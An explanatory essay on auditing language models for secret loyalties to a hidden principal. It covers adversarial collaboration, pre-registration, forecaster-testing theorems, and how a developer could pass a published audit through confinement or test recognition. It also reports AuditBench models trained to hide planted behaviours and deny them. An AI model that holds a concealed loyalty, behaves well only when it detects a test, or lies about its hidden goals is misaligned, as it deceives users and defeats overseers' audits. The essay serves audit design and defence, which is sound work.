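# Agreeing on AI loyalty audits in advance when the developer can train to the test

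## Secret loyalties, audits and criteria agreed in advance

An AI audit tests whether a claim about an AI system is true, and is usually done by people outside the company that built the system. The claim may concern accuracy, fairness, security or whose interests the system serves. Government offices now use large language models for drafting, research and analysis, and a model that quietly favoured one person could benefit that person greatly. Researchers call such a hidden disposition a secret loyalty. Auditing for one is difficult because the company that supplies the model may have put the loyalty there, and a government that tests the model may have favourites of its own. Scientists who disagree sometimes handle this kind of distrust by agreeing on a test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone runs it.

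### What a secret loyalty is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an AI company executive or some other powerful party. Disclosure separates this from ordinary partiality. If a company states openly that its model recommends the company's own products, customers and regulators can object, or buy elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues want technical means of finding secret loyalties because people cannot respond this way to a loyalty they do not know about.

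In a hypothetical case, a company sells an assistant that civil servants, journalists and bankers use, and a former employee claims that it favours the company's chief executive. It behaves as a good assistant should on most tasks, but it skews work that could help or hurt her in her favour. When it summarises a complaint to the competition authority, it leaves out the two most damaging paragraphs. When it writes a briefing for directors who want to replace her, it dwells on the cost of replacing her. She is the principal, and the activation condition, or when the loyalty shows, is any task whose outcome affects her interests.

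Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which loyalties vary. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model's continuous assessment of context. The chief executive's model might favour her only when a certain code word appeared in the prompt, or it might look for an opportunity in every conversation. Action breadth ranges from one pre-specified action to whatever the model judges useful. The model might insert the same flattering sentence each time, or it might work out whether an omission, a delay or a piece of advice would serve her best.

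A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions hardly differs from a backdoor, an older kind of attack in which a fixed trigger sets off a fixed response. With a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal and the model determines the behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* develops this contrast at length. Researchers have so far built only the narrow kind. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme for someone across all situations, though they think this may change soon. The chief executive's model needs less capability than that because it only has to recognise her interests and slant a summary to suit them. Its loyalty therefore falls somewhere in the middle on both dimensions.

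Forethought's wording also requires that somebody caused the loyalty intentionally, which matters for an audit. In 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model having information about who made it. Unintended behavior of this kind is not a secret loyalty under Forethought's stricter wording, but to an auditor the outputs could look the same as those of a model made loyal on purpose. Testing a model can show that it favors someone, but showing that somebody intended this takes training records, logs or a witness.

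### Who might install one, and who might look for it

Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as parties who might tamper with a model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive who wants a loyal model now needs engineers to build it, and an engineer may talk. Once AI systems do the engineering, the executive could direct them to make the next generation loyal to her without any other human knowing, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that senior executives have direct access to training infrastructure, can get round security and monitoring, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. Its author worries about states for similar reasons, and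 expects several of them to have covert insiders at the leading companies. These arguments rest on access and motive, and the evidence supporting them comes from laboratory demonstrations rather than from a case of an executive doing this.

The developer has two roles in the audit. It is the audited party, which supplies the model, decides how much of it the auditors may see, and knows its training history better than anyone. It is also a suspect, because the model may secretly serve the person who runs the company. Most of the staff may be innocent and want the audit to succeed, but an honest safety team that receives the test plan may still report to that person. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds against senior executives as well as outsiders.

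A government could do the testing instead, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a similar conflict of interest there. In the United States, the bodies that could look for hidden loyalties include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, both in the executive branch. They have good reason to catch a model that favours its maker or a foreign power, but not one that favours the executive. The executive also has the means to obtain such a model. It grants or withholds export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products agencies may buy, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. No one has to give an order, because a firm that depends on a regulator learns to guess what the regulator would like. The think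 tank proposes an evaluator outside the executive, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

The commentary overstates its case by placing every institution able to evaluate frontier models inside the executive branch. Independent evaluators exist, as it acknowledges elsewhere, though most can only query a model. But its point about incentives still holds. An executive-branch evaluator might scrutinize a model harshly if the company's chief executive had quarrelled with the administration and leniently if she were close to it. The same problem applies outside the executive branch, since members of Congress have partisan interests, an auditor paid by the company wants the next contract, and a competitor would gain from a scandal.

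This is the argument for rival auditors, who come from camps that distrust one another and may differ in their ties to the developer. Davidson and colleagues recommend adversarial testing by several independent groups. That is a weaker safeguard, because independent groups may all share a blind spot or a patron. If known critics of the chief executive sign a verdict that clears her model, people who distrust her have some reason to believe it.

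How much an auditor can find depends on access. In a black-box audit, the auditors send prompts to the model and see only its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. In a white-box audit, they can also inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. That may let them find signs that a model gives one person special treatment even when its answers don't show it. Training data, code and internal documents can provide further evidence, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) groups under "outside-the-box access". A loyalty audit probably needs a high level of access, since *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that model access matters more for detecting manipulation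 and lies than for traditional fairness audits.

### Agreeing on a test before running it

Rival auditors can draw opposite conclusions from the same result, a problem familiar to social scientists. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2025) describes opposed scholars who keep producing findings separately and never resolve their disagreement. It also cites experiments in which researchers who analysed the same dataset often reached different conclusions. With the chief executive's model, one camp might take three slanted answers in 200 as proof of a secret loyalty while the other dismissed them as noise.

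Pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, deals with part of this. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the idea to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that one should put the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. A 1997 US law was the first to require registration of clinical trials.

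The Registered Report, a format that psychology journals introduced in 2013, adds a promise from the journal. Authors first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the authors keep to the plan. The authors then typically deposit the plan in a repository, openly or under a temporary embargo, and carry out the research. Reviewers check the finished paper against the plan and may not reopen the methods. Recording the hypotheses and analysis in advance keeps authors from presenting a surprise as a prediction, or from trying ten analyses and reporting the best one. The journal's promise keeps it from favoring positive results. One study in psychology found that 56% of Registered Reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 4% of regular articles. Chambers and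 Tzavella caution that authors may bring riskier hypotheses to the format, or may be more scrupulous to begin with, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

A pre-registered plan binds the team that wrote it, but the team's opponents can still call it the wrong plan. In an adversarial collaboration, both sides write the plan together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) includes a protocol for doing so. The paper presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal acknowledges that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already run a similar collaboration.

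Under the protocol, the two sides may appoint a colleague they both trust as arbiter. They agree on the details of the first study before it begins. Each side tries to name results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and states how it would interpret results that went against it. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them later. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more. They also agree in advance to publish jointly, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate, so neither side can block publication. The protocol also includes deadlines to prevent delays from causing conflict.

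Ralph Hertwig, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers had tried this on a dispute about Linda, an imaginary woman whose description suggests she is a feminist. Many people rate it likelier that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right. Hertwig held that the error disappears when people estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. He attributed earlier results to the contrary to some readers taking "bank tellers and feminists" to cover women who were either, and proposed the clearer wording "and are". Kahneman predicted that the error would persist with that wording. Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

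In the first experiment the error persisted, as Kahneman had predicted, although a second story about a man called James produced no error with any wording. Hertwig used his extra study to remove the unrelated filler category that participants had also been judging, and with his wording the error disappeared. Kahneman used his to include several fillers, and the error returned. They never agreed on why. In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman drew the general lesson that "People don't change their minds."

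The recorded predictions did keep the scoring fair. The results also depended on the fillers, whose effect none of the three had foreseen. A language model's answer may likewise depend on the text around the question, so an audit agreement that leaves the wording of the prompts open leaves room to dispute the result. Before the chief executive's model had answered anything, a critic of the company and an auditor on good terms with it would each write down what they would accept as evidence of a loyalty and what they would conclude if the result went the other way. An arbiter would keep both statements and the transcripts.

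### The five parts of an audit criterion

The two camps sign an audit criterion, meaning everything that determines the verdict. It has five parts: the question, the suspected principals, the test method, the test items and the pass threshold. Distinguishing these parts is useful because auditors can publish one and withhold another.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users with extreme views towards harmful acts that would favour one particular politician. They planted this hidden behaviour so that they could measure how well audits work. They gave auditors five levels of knowledge, from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives up to both the principal and the activation condition. Knowing the principal helped, but detection stayed low even then.

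It is therefore worth debating which principals an audit should test for, and the list can be limited. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to 2,000 more if one counts every insider with access to training infrastructure. Testing for loyalty to each of them takes a lot of work, because favouritism shows only across many situations.

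Lamerton and Roger's method included five fixed questioning techniques, among them asking the model outright and writing the opening words of its reply for it. The method also included scoring by a second AI model, which matched human labels on 45 of 50 sample conversations and wrongly labeled the other five as showing a loyalty. The items were ten hand-written prompts for each technique, with three answers to each prompt.

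Lamerton and Roger set no pass mark, and their results show how hard it would be to choose one. In 20 automated audits that used full knowledge of the loyalty, the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking output 70% of the time. A rule that failed any model for a single loyal-looking answer would have failed this clean model. Comparisons are a better guide, and they made these with untrained models and with four other politicians in the principal's place.

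A criterion for the chief executive's model could follow the same lines, here with invented numbers:

| Part | What it fixes | For the chief executive's model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the auditors want to know | Does the model treat the chief executive more favourably than comparable people, in ways the company has not disclosed? |
| Suspected principals | Whose interests the model may serve | The chief executive and, as a separate suspect, the company. The heads of four other firms serve as comparisons. |
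| Test method | How the auditors test and score | Black-box. The model receives each task in five versions, one for each executive, with otherwise identical invented documents. Graders who cannot see the name mark each answer favourable, neutral or unfavourable. |
| Test items | The exact prompts | 200 tasks, such as summarising a complaint to the competition authority, briefing directors on a motion to replace the chief executive, or choosing which emails an investigator should read first. |
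| Pass threshold | Which results count as pass or fail | Fail if the share of favourable answers is more than 10 percentage points higher for her than the average for the other four; pass if the gap is under 5 points. In between, each camp may propose one further round. |

Some of the tasks have to set the chief executive's interests against the company's, as the motion to replace her does. Otherwise a model that merely promotes its maker would look like one that serves her. The documents also need to be invented, because if the model drew on real records, a chief executive with a better record would get better summaries, and the difference wouldn't be evidence of a secret loyalty.

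The camps have the most to negotiate when setting the threshold. The critic wants it low to avoid passing a secretly loyal model, and the company's friend wants it high because a false alarm could ruin an honest firm. They could run the same 200 tasks on models from other developers, who have no obvious reason to favour her, and see how large a gap arises by chance.

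## Why an audited developer is unlike nature

When two camps of auditors sign a criterion for the chief executive's model, they copy a practice from science. But a physicist's particles cannot read the agreement, and the company that built the model can. The argument that this breaks the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agreeing on a test in advance works in science because it binds the investigators.
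2. Investigators can publish the agreement safely because the thing they study does not respond to it.
3. A developer can read a published audit criterion and alter the model before the audit.
4. Publishing the criterion therefore changes what the audit measures.

Suppose the camps post all 200 tasks and the 10-point threshold online a month before the audit. They chose the tasks to sample how the model behaves wherever the chief executive's interests are at stake. If the company then trains the model to treat her neutrally in those tasks, the audit will measure very little beyond the model's behaviour on them.

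### How firmly agreement binds investigators

An episode from Kahneman's lecture counts against the first premise. About twenty years before the Linda experiments, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, were studying a visual effect and disagreed about the role of attention in it. Several times, he designed an experiment and she agreed that the result he expected would contradict her theory. Each time, the result came out as he had predicted, and within minutes she had a plausible explanation of why it fitted her view. Then she designed a test of his theory. He accepted the test, the result came out as she had expected, and he rejected it.

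Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory to its consequences. Reconciling their theory with the result their opponent predicts would take an extra assumption that is hard to find, so they provisionally concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can find that assumption much more easily by working backwards. They sincerely believe their only mistake was failing to notice that the experiment proved nothing.

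An agreement does not guarantee that anyone will change their mind, and Kahneman did not expect it to. Rival theorists in a twenty-million-dollar programme of adversarial collaborations on consciousness promise to take unwelcome results seriously, and he predicted that they would break that promise. He still thought such projects could advance science, because outsiders can see when a theorist keeps revising a theory to save it. The programme also has neutral laboratories collect the data.

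An audit has outsiders too, such as a regulator or the company's board. Suppose the chief executive's model shows a gap of 12 points in her favour, and the auditor who is close to the company then notices that the invented documents describe her more warmly than the other executives. The objection may be correct, but the regulator can look up what this auditor signed, see that a gap above 10 points counted as a failure, and ask why nobody raised the wording earlier. The first premise holds if "binds" means that investigators cannot quietly change what they said they would accept.

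### Wiener's two devils

The classic statement of the second premise is in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener describes the scientist as playing against disorder and asks whether this opponent is a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The terms come from an old religious dispute in which the Manichaeans held that evil was a power in its own right, at war with good, and Augustine held that it was only the absence of good.

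The Manichaean devil will use any trick to win. It keeps its policy secret, bluffs, and changes the policy as soon as it suspects someone has worked it out. The Augustinian devil is a measure of our own ignorance. Uncovering it may take all our resources, but it does not then change its behaviour to confuse us again. Wiener thought that science faces the Augustinian kind, and quoted Einstein's remark that God may be subtle but is not plain mean.

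A physicist can spend years on a problem and try many bad ideas, because nature does not adapt to defeat them. Wiener said that a scientist's work is therefore governed by his best moments, while a chess player's is governed by his worst, because an alert opponent punishes a single mistake. He added that he had done effective science while losing at chess through carelessness. An auditor who accidentally reveals test items is in the chess player's position, because the developer can train the AI on them before the audit begins.

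Wiener thought it a mistake to treat either devil as the other. A scientist's habit of regarding his opponent as honourable tends to make him "the dupe of unprincipled people in war and in politics". But a scientist who treats nature as a cheat is like a detective who spends his time guarding against tricks nobody will play. Wiener could recommend naivety to physicists because long experience had shown them that nature does not actively resist, but auditors have no comparable experience with developers.

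Auditors also don't know whether a developer is trying to hide a loyalty from them. If xAI's account of Grok 4 is right, the model consulted Musk's views by accident, and nobody had tried to hide it. Ordinary users found the behaviour, and open tests work well on favouritism of that sort. A developer that deliberately installed a loyalty would try to conceal it, and an auditor who plans for that will waste some effort on every honest company.

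### Subjects that do respond

Wiener limited his claim to inanimate nature. He mentioned two exceptions among living things: people with hysteria, whose symptoms are often directed at an audience, and germs, which may mutate just when medicine seems to have beaten them. Both suggest an objection to the second premise, because psychologists and doctors study things that respond and still pre-register their studies.

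Participants in psychology experiments look for clues about what the experimenter hopes to find, and may behave accordingly. Martin Orne called these clues demand characteristics in a 1962 paper, *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*. Psychologists deal with the problem by giving participants a cover story or by not telling them which condition they are in. Often they also don't tell the staff who meet the participants, because the staff might give it away.

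Psychologists can therefore make advance agreements about responsive subjects, but they do so by keeping the agreements from those subjects. Hertwig and Kahneman knew what each answer about Linda would mean for their dispute. Had the participants read the protocol first, their answers would have been much weaker evidence. This narrows the second premise to the claim that an open agreement is safe when the thing studied cannot read it or has no opportunity to. It also gives the conclusion some support, because psychologists found that they had to hide their hypotheses from responsive subjects.

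Hiding the hypothesis is harder in an audit than in a psychology experiment. A volunteer in an experiment usually stays for an hour and loses nothing if the hypothesis turns out to be true. The developer has months, a staff of engineers and a great deal to lose, and it supplies the model being tested. Auditors who use a cover story have to deceive the developer, and perhaps the model too, if it can tell when somebody is testing it.

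A developer can respond to an audit plan before the first test takes place, whereas bacteria respond to a drug and not to the plan for testing it. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones multiply, and after a while the drug stops working. But registering a trial publicly doesn't change the bacteria, so the trial can give a correct answer about the bacteria of that year, even if the answer later goes out of date.

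Like the bacteria, a developer could also adapt to a test without reading anything about it. Suppose the company submits a model, learns only that it failed, and keeps changing and resubmitting it until a version passes. The company has then selected a model for passing, perhaps without understanding what the auditors objected to. An honest company could do this by accident. Keeping the criterion secret does not prevent it, so auditors also need to limit how often a developer can submit.

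Computer security routinely deals with opponents who adapt, and there is some dispute about whether a science of security is possible under those conditions. In a 2017 paper on security as a scientific pursuit, Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot found little agreement on what "scientific" should mean in the field, and complained that security researchers make little use of practices that other sciences have settled on. Their complaint suggests that auditors should not abandon advance agreement altogether just because an opponent adapts.

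### What the developer needs

The third premise holds only if the developer learns the criterion, has time to act on it, and can change how the model behaves in the audit while keeping its loyalty unchanged outside the audit. The developer learns the criterion when it is published. If the auditors already hold a frozen copy of the model by then, the developer learns it too late to change the version they will test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, show that a company can build a product to behave well only when tested.

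Training to the test would be harmless if the tasks covered every situation in which the loyalty could show. A company that trained its model to treat the chief executive like anyone else in all of them would have removed the favouritism, which is what the auditors wanted. But people use an assistant in far more situations than 200 tasks can represent, and a loyalty with a narrow activation condition may show in very few of them. Training on the published tasks might also change the model's behaviour on similar tasks and weaken the loyalty in general, or it might only teach the model to recognise the published ones. How much publication damages an audit depends on which of these happens.

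### Forecasters who know the test

Economists have studied a formal version of this problem. In it, a forecaster named Bob claims to know the chance of rain each day. Alice knows nothing about the weather and wants a test that a real expert will pass and an impostor will fail. She announces her test before Bob makes any forecasts.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, begin with a simple case. Alice compares Bob's average forecast with the share of days on which it rained, and rejects him if the two are still too far apart after a fixed number of days. Write *f* for a day's forecast, and *x* for what happened, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. After *m* days the gap is

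R = (1/*m*) × the sum of (*f* − *x*) over those days.

Bob can keep this gap small without knowing anything about the weather. He forecasts 50% on the first day. After that, he forecasts 100% whenever his average forecast is below the share of rainy days and 0% whenever it is above. His first forecast is off by one half, and from then on the running sum of his errors is always +½ or −½. The gap after *m* days is therefore exactly 1/(2*m*) whatever the weather, which is half a percentage point after 100 days.

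Alice could set a harder test by requiring Bob's forecasts to be calibrated. This means that it rained on about 30% of the days when he gave a chance of about 30%, and likewise for every other figure. Forecasts of 0% and 100% that only balance each other out will generally fail. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too, whatever the weather, if he uses a random device to choose his forecasts.

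Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends far beyond calibration. For any test that is based on forecasts and outcomes and does not reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, Bob can produce forecasts that will pass on every possible sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 theorem covers testers with data sets of unlimited length. If a true expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, for any δ > 0. For example, if true experts have a 95% chance of passing a test, an impostor can have a chance of almost 95%.

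The proof treats the situation as a game between Bob and Nature. Nature chooses the weather, possibly at random, and Bob chooses his forecasts. He wins if the test never rejects him, and Nature wins if it does. Because Alice wants to be fair to every possible expert, her test seldom rejects the true odds, whatever they are. If Bob knew the odds Nature was using, he could therefore announce them and win with probability at least 1 − ε. The minimax theorem then implies, under some technical conditions, that even an impostor who doesn't know Nature's strategy has a single random strategy that does almost as well against all of them.

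The 2008 theorem rests on three assumptions. The test must be unlikely to reject the truth, whatever the truth is. It must use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts Bob made along the way. And Bob must know the test, or at least the odds with which Alice will choose among several tests. Choosing a test by lottery therefore doesn't help Alice if Bob knows the odds. He does need to know the test or the odds, because Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that no single strategy can pass all such tests.

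Relaxing the other assumptions can also help Alice. She might require Bob to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for each day after every possible run of weather, including runs that never occur. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, proved that some test of complete theories is certain to pass a true expert, while an impostor, however he randomises, is sure to fail it on some sequences of weather. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, built such a test without that assumption, but warned against expecting too much from it, because an impostor can fail the test but they do not claim that he is likely to.

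Alice may also restrict which theories she will consider. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. For the kind of theory the paper allows, an informed expert passes the test and an uninformed one cannot manipulate it.

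Adding a second forecaster changes the problem more. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple reputation-based test can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test of whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. A true expert is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, and false experts fail in all but a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

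### From forecasts to model audits

These theorems do not apply directly to an audit for secret loyalties. In them, Bob is ignorant, wants to look informed, and cares only about passing. The company knows what it built and wants to look innocent, but if it passes by removing the loyalty, it loses what it wanted to protect. It therefore has to satisfy the auditors while keeping the loyalty working, and a broad enough test may make it impossible to do both.

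The auditors do share Alice's difficulty about fairness. An audit that often fails honest companies is useless, so they want a low false alarm rate. But if a secretly loyal model answers the published items as a clean model would, a black-box audit will pass both equally often, so lowering the false alarm rate also makes it easier for the secretly loyal model to pass. This argument doesn't need a minimax theorem, but it does assume that the company can train such a model and that the auditors use only the published items.

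White-box access may help for a reason similar to the one behind the results on complete theories, where Alice did better when she could see what Bob would have forecast after weather that didn't occur. A model's weights determine how it would respond to every prompt, including those nobody sends, so an auditor who has them has something like Bob's complete theory. This is an analogy, not a theorem, and its obvious weakness is that an auditor can't look up a model's behavior the way Alice can look up any forecast in Bob's theory. It is hard to tell from billions of numbers what a model will do when, for example, a certain executive's job is at risk.

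A test that identifies the informed expert works only if one of the experts is informed, which limits its use to auditors. Two rival auditors may disagree about the chief executive's model when neither knows whether she had a loyalty installed. The former employee who made the accusation might know, and could tell the auditors where to look.

Proving that a winning strategy exists is also different from finding one. Olszewski and Sandroni mention work by Lance Fortnow and Vohra on tests that an impostor could pass only with a great deal of computation. A company has a similar practical problem, because it may know every test item and still fail to train a model that behaves well on all of them and stays loyal elsewhere. Only experiments on real models can show how hard such training is.

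### The two jobs of agreement in advance

In physics, one public document can both stop investigators from changing what results they will accept and set a fair test. Auditors have to handle these two tasks separately. A signed criterion still holds the critic and the company's friend to what they said they would accept, even if the company has read it. Kahneman's experience with Treisman, in which honest people explained away the results of an agreed test within minutes, shows why they need this commitment. But once the test is published, it stays fair only if something else prevents the company from training to it.

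Losing the fair test also makes the agreement harder to enforce. Suppose the chief executive's model passes the published tasks with a gap of 3 points, and the critic says the company must have trained the model on those tasks. This may be the kind of excuse Kahneman described, or it may be true, and no one can tell which from the signed record.

The camps can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what each result on published tasks will mean. If the model fails by a clear margin, that is strong evidence of favouritism, because the company had a month with the tasks in which to remove it. If the model passes, the result supports the company only as far as the auditors can show that the company did not train the model for the test. The critic should state this limit before the audit, because it will not be credible afterwards.

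## How a developer can pass a published loyalty test

Suppose the chief executive's model shows no gap on the 200 test tasks. It may never have been loyal to her. But if it was loyal when the tasks were published a month earlier, the company could have got this score by removing the loyalty, by limiting it to situations the test doesn't cover, or by supplying a model that recognises the test.

If the company removed the loyalty, the model now treats her like the other four executives, both in the published tasks and when a civil servant or a banker uses it for real work. An auditor who gives it new tasks of any kind finds no gap between her and the others. The auditors wanted this result, and they have no reason to mind if the company acted only because it feared failing.

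A model can also pass through confinement, which means it shows its loyalty only in kinds of task that the test leaves out. Suppose the published tasks include summaries, briefings and sorting emails, but not translation. The model summarises every complaint about the chief executive fairly, whether or not an auditor wrote it, but softens the criticism when it translates a foreign newspaper's article about her. An auditor could send another thousand complaints without noticing anything, and would have to think of testing translation to find the problem.

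A model that recognises the test gives a full summary when the prompt looks like an auditor's task, but leaves out the two most damaging paragraphs when a real official asks for the same thing. An auditor would catch this with ordinary summary tasks, without needing a new kind of task, as long as nothing in the prompts revealed that an auditor had written them.

Confinement and recognition can overlap, since a model that is fair only on the 200 published prompts fits either description. The distinction still matters because an auditor who suspects confinement should vary the kind of task, while one who suspects recognition should make the tasks look more like real work. The published score doesn't help detect either problem because it is the same in every case, and rerunning the same 200 tasks would only reproduce it.

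### How much loyalty a perfect score can leave

A small model shows what is at stake. Take all the situations in which the loyalty would show, and let *c* be the share that the test covers. Assume that training to the published test removes the loyalty in the covered situations and changes nothing elsewhere. The score becomes perfect, and the share of the loyalty that remains is

1 − *c*.

If the model would have slanted 10,000 answers a year in the chief executive's favour without the training, it still slants 7,000 afterwards when *c* = 0.3 and 500 when *c* = 0.95. The auditors see a gap of zero in both cases, so they cannot work out *c* from it.

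| How the model passes | Gap on the published tasks | Slanted answers left if *c* = 0.3 | Slanted answers left if *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company removed the loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The loyalty is confined to uncovered situations | 0 | 7,000 | 500 |
| The model recognises the test | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row doesn't depend on *c*. Covering many kinds of task protects against confinement, but a model that can tell the auditors' complaints from real ones may still slant all the real ones.

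The assumption that training on the published tasks changes nothing elsewhere may be too pessimistic. If the training also removes a share *g* of the loyalty in the situations those tasks leave out, (1 − *c*) × (1 − *g*) of the original loyalty remains. With *c* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, that is 35%, or 3,500 slanted answers. Auditors would have to measure *g*, and the company could deliberately keep it close to zero.

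Counting answers may also overstate how well the test works. The chief executive gains far more from a slanted briefing on the day the directors vote on her future than from a kind word in a routine summary. If the 5% that the test misses includes that briefing, a figure of 0.95 is misleadingly high. A better *c* would weight each situation by how much she could gain from the AI's loyalty in it.

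### Models trained not to confess

Every developer can anticipate that auditors will ask a model outright whether it has a hidden agenda. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to pass this test. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everybody else normally. The team used the label "Secret Loyalty" for a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

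Each behaviour comes in four versions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations that display it, and half from invented documents that describe it. Many admitted their behaviour when asked, so the team then trained all of them not to admit it, some with a milder method and some with a stronger one.

According to the project's announcement in March 2026, the stronger training cut the confession rate on test prompts from about 9% to about 1% for models taught from conversations, and from about 51% to about 2% for models taught from documents. The test prompts had not appeared in the training, so the models had learned not to confess in answer to new questions as well. All 56 models still showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

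In terms of the coverage model, the effects of training spread easily to other questions about hidden agendas but hardly at all to the hidden agenda itself. An auditor who only asked the models about hidden agendas would have passed nearly all of them. This is a simple case of confinement, and it is a reason to doubt that training to a published test will generally fix what the test doesn't cover.

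Sheshadri and colleagues then measured how often an auditor could find the behaviours by other means. The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and it was not told which behaviour to look for. It questioned the model at length, sometimes with an extra tool, and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The team ran 16 investigations for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

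The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time against models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time against models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Both groups contained the same 14 behaviours.

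Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations across all the models. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied pieces of text for the planted model to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Most of the improvement came from the models that had learned from documents. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat.

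White-box tools did not reliably help the auditing agent either. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% against the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points against models with the stronger training. The agent wasted time on false leads, or had the right evidence and failed to draw the conclusion. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

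One success is relevant to the chief executive's case because the planted behaviour, praising Anthropic's researchers, was a form of favouritism. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, since the agent had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model kept its activation condition hidden only when it wrote as the assistant.

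The agent had to submit ten guesses about every model and could never clear one, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate. The team also trained its models not to confess but didn't train them against a published list of tasks, so AuditBench doesn't show how well a company could prepare for the two camps' 200 tasks. Auditors of the chief executive's model would have an easier start because they would already have a named suspect. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training can leave readable traces inside a model, so real cases may be harder to find than planted ones.

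### The test that Volkswagen's cars recognised

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a company can pass a fully published test just by recognizing when it is being run. In the American laboratory test for city driving, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes. It covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles per hour, with frequent stops. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the authorities publish the speed pattern and the other conditions so that an independent party can run the test transparently and fairly. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what conditions a car will encounter during the test.

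Volkswagen's software tracked signs such as elapsed time and distance travelled, and switched off some of the emission controls when these did not fit a standard test. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that, with those controls left on, the filter that traps soot would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. The software let Volkswagen avoid solving that problem by running the controls fully only during tests, for half an hour at a time.

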